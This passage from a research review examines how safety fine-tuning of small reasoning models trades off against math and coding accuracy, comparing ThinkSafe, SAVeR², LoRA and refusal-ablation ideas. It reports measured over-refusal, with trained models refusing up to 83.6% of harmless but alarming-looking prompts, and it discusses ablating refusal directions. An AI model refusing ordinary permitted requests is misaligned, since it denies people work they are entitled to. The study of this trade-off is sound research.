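Refusal takes very little training. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from one of the datasets, the average share of safe replies rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on which one they used. They conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

The models given safety training on ten examples refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, while s1.1-7B had refused none before safety training. The researchers don't report these models' mathematics scores. Ten examples seem unlikely to overwrite much mathematical knowledge, so a large drop in those scores would suggest that the refusals had spread to mathematics problems.

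### Losses without refusals

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a small model can lose reasoning ability without refusing more. They trained seven reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on several safety datasets, then measured false refusals and mathematical performance. The table shows two of the Qwen3 models, with the average taken over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA.

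| Model and safety data | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MATH500 (%) | Reasoning average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, before safety training | 5.2 | 71.7 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DirectRefusal | 83.6 | 67.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SafeChain | 0.0 | 62.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before safety training | 1.2 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DirectRefusal | 61.6 | 88.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SafeChain | 1.6 | 85.7 | 60.9 |

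After SafeChain training, Qwen3-0.6B refused none of the harmless prompts that were made to look dangerous, but it lost 9.3 points on MATH500. Leaked refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the loss, and ablating refusal components should restore little of it. The result doesn't show whether training damaged the weights the model uses for mathematics or changed how it writes its solutions.

DirectRefusal had nearly the opposite effect on Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts but lost less than a point of reasoning accuracy. A model can therefore refuse many alarming but harmless requests and still solve math problems about as well as before. This agrees with the weak refusal signal that Chu and colleagues measured on GSM8K.

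Lee and colleagues also tested whether the source of the safety data matters when the models are of similar size. They had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write safety data for each other. Qwen's reasoning average fell 22.6 points, to about 42%. That is below the DeepSeek model's own 53.8%, so Qwen lost more than it would have by falling to the level of the model it was imitating. This supports the idea that training on unfamiliar text damages reasoning, but the data also included replies to harmless prompts, so the loss may not come from the refusals.

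Removing the thinking from refusals, while keeping it for harmless prompts, lowered the reasoning average from 67.6% to 64.1% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and from 44.0% to 42.0% in Qwen3-0.6B. Teaching a model to refuse without thinking may therefore contribute to the tax, but these losses are far smaller than those from full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal.

Some score changes probably reflect answer format. Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 85.3% to 93.0%, but its score on the harder MATH500 problems fell from 94.2% to 93.5%. Safety data are unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic that much, so it may have started giving answers in a form the grader accepted.

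### Changing fewer weights

Lee and colleagues did all their training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. Training on DirectRefusal changed their seven models' reasoning averages by between −4.7 and +1.9 points, whereas full fine-tuning on the same data in another study lowered s1.1-7B's score by 39.3 points. The studies used different models and tests, but the gap suggests that much of the reasoning loss comes from changing the model more than refusal requires.

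*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) supports this. It reports that LoRA made models about as safe as full training did while keeping their mathematics, science and coding scores close to the original. The best results needed only a correction of rank 1, which has the form

W′x = Wx + a(b·x)

Here W is the original weight matrix, x is its input, and a and b are vectors learned in training. The correction always points along a, and b determines how strong it is on each input. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The correction works much like steering whose strength depends on the prompt. If b responds to harmful requests but not to arithmetic, the correction will hardly affect arithmetic.

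### Training methods with little or no tax

In Lee and colleagues' own method, ThinkSafe, the model writes its own safety training data. They tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the replies that a separate safety model accepts, and remove the instruction before training on them. The training data also includes the model's usual replies to harmless requests.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning tasks. At each step they compared the gradient for safety, s, with the gradient for reasoning, g. If s·g is negative, following the safety gradient would make reasoning worse, so they replaced s with

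s′ = s − g(s·g)/(g·g)

For example, if s = (3, −1) and g = (0, 2), then s·g = −2 and g·g = 4, so s′ = (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). This removes the part of s that opposed reasoning. The formula resembles directional ablation, but it changes a training step instead of an activation.

The next table gives results for small models. The reasoning average covers different tests in each study, and Sun and colleagues' average includes two coding tests.

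| Method | Model | Harmful replies, before → after (%) | Reasoning average, before → after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4 → 40.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-4B | 38.2 → 9.6 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| ThinkSafe | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3 → 27.1 | 67.7 → 67.6 |
| Rewritten DirectRefusal with a form of LoRA | s1.1-7B | 61.7 → 1.3 | 57.8 → 59.2 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.1 → 0.6 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
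| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 → 1.0 | 65.5 → 64.8 |

An average can hide a loss on one kind of task. After SAVeR² training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of contest programming, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 166 problems, so the model solved ten fewer. The drop is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, but all six other safety-trained versions of the model also scored lower on this test. On HumanEval's simpler Python problems, the SAVeR² score rose by half a point. Correcting the gradient made only a small difference, raising accuracy from 32.5% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 90.6% to 93.1% on MATH500.

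*AdvChain* (2025) reports similarly small changes after safety training. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4% on MATH500, while its score fell from 37.6% to 36.5% on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B's scores fell from 97.0% to 96.2% on MATH500 and from 53.0% to 52.4% on LiveCodeBench.

Another way to limit damage is to pull the weights back towards their starting values throughout training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did this with VibeThinker-3B, using 30 training prompts. They report fewer unsafe replies and largely unchanged accuracy on a mathematics test.

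None of these results shows reasoning being recovered by ablation. Training on the rewritten data produced a model that scored 48.7%, but it did not improve the model that had already fallen to 18.5%. Training differently can show that a loss is avoidable, but researchers have to intervene in the affected model to find out whether its loss is reversible.

### What ablation could bring back

No published study appears to have ablated refusal components in a model with a measured safety tax and then retested its mathematics or coding. Yin and colleagues ablated heads that suppress refusal, and ablating those heads makes a model refuse more. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated a refusal direction and retested mathematics, but they had no scores from before safety training.

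The recovery fraction should be near 0 if training overwrote weights used for mathematics, and near 1 if refusal leaked into it. The other two causes give less definite predictions:

- If the model thinks for less time, the fraction should be near 0 when it learned brevity separately from refusal. It could be higher after DirectRefusal, because the short thinking and the refusal always occur together in that dataset and may depend on the same components.
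- If the model's style has shifted, the fraction should be low, unless the ablation also happens to restore its usual way of writing solutions.

In an invented example, a model solves 60% of problems before safety training, 50% after it and 52% once researchers ablate its refusal components. The recovery fraction is

(52 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.2

If the refusals had stopped and matched random ablations left the score at 50%, this would suggest that refusal had hidden about a fifth of the lost ability. Safety training could have removed the ability behind the other eight points, unless the ablation caused new errors that cancelled part of a larger gain.
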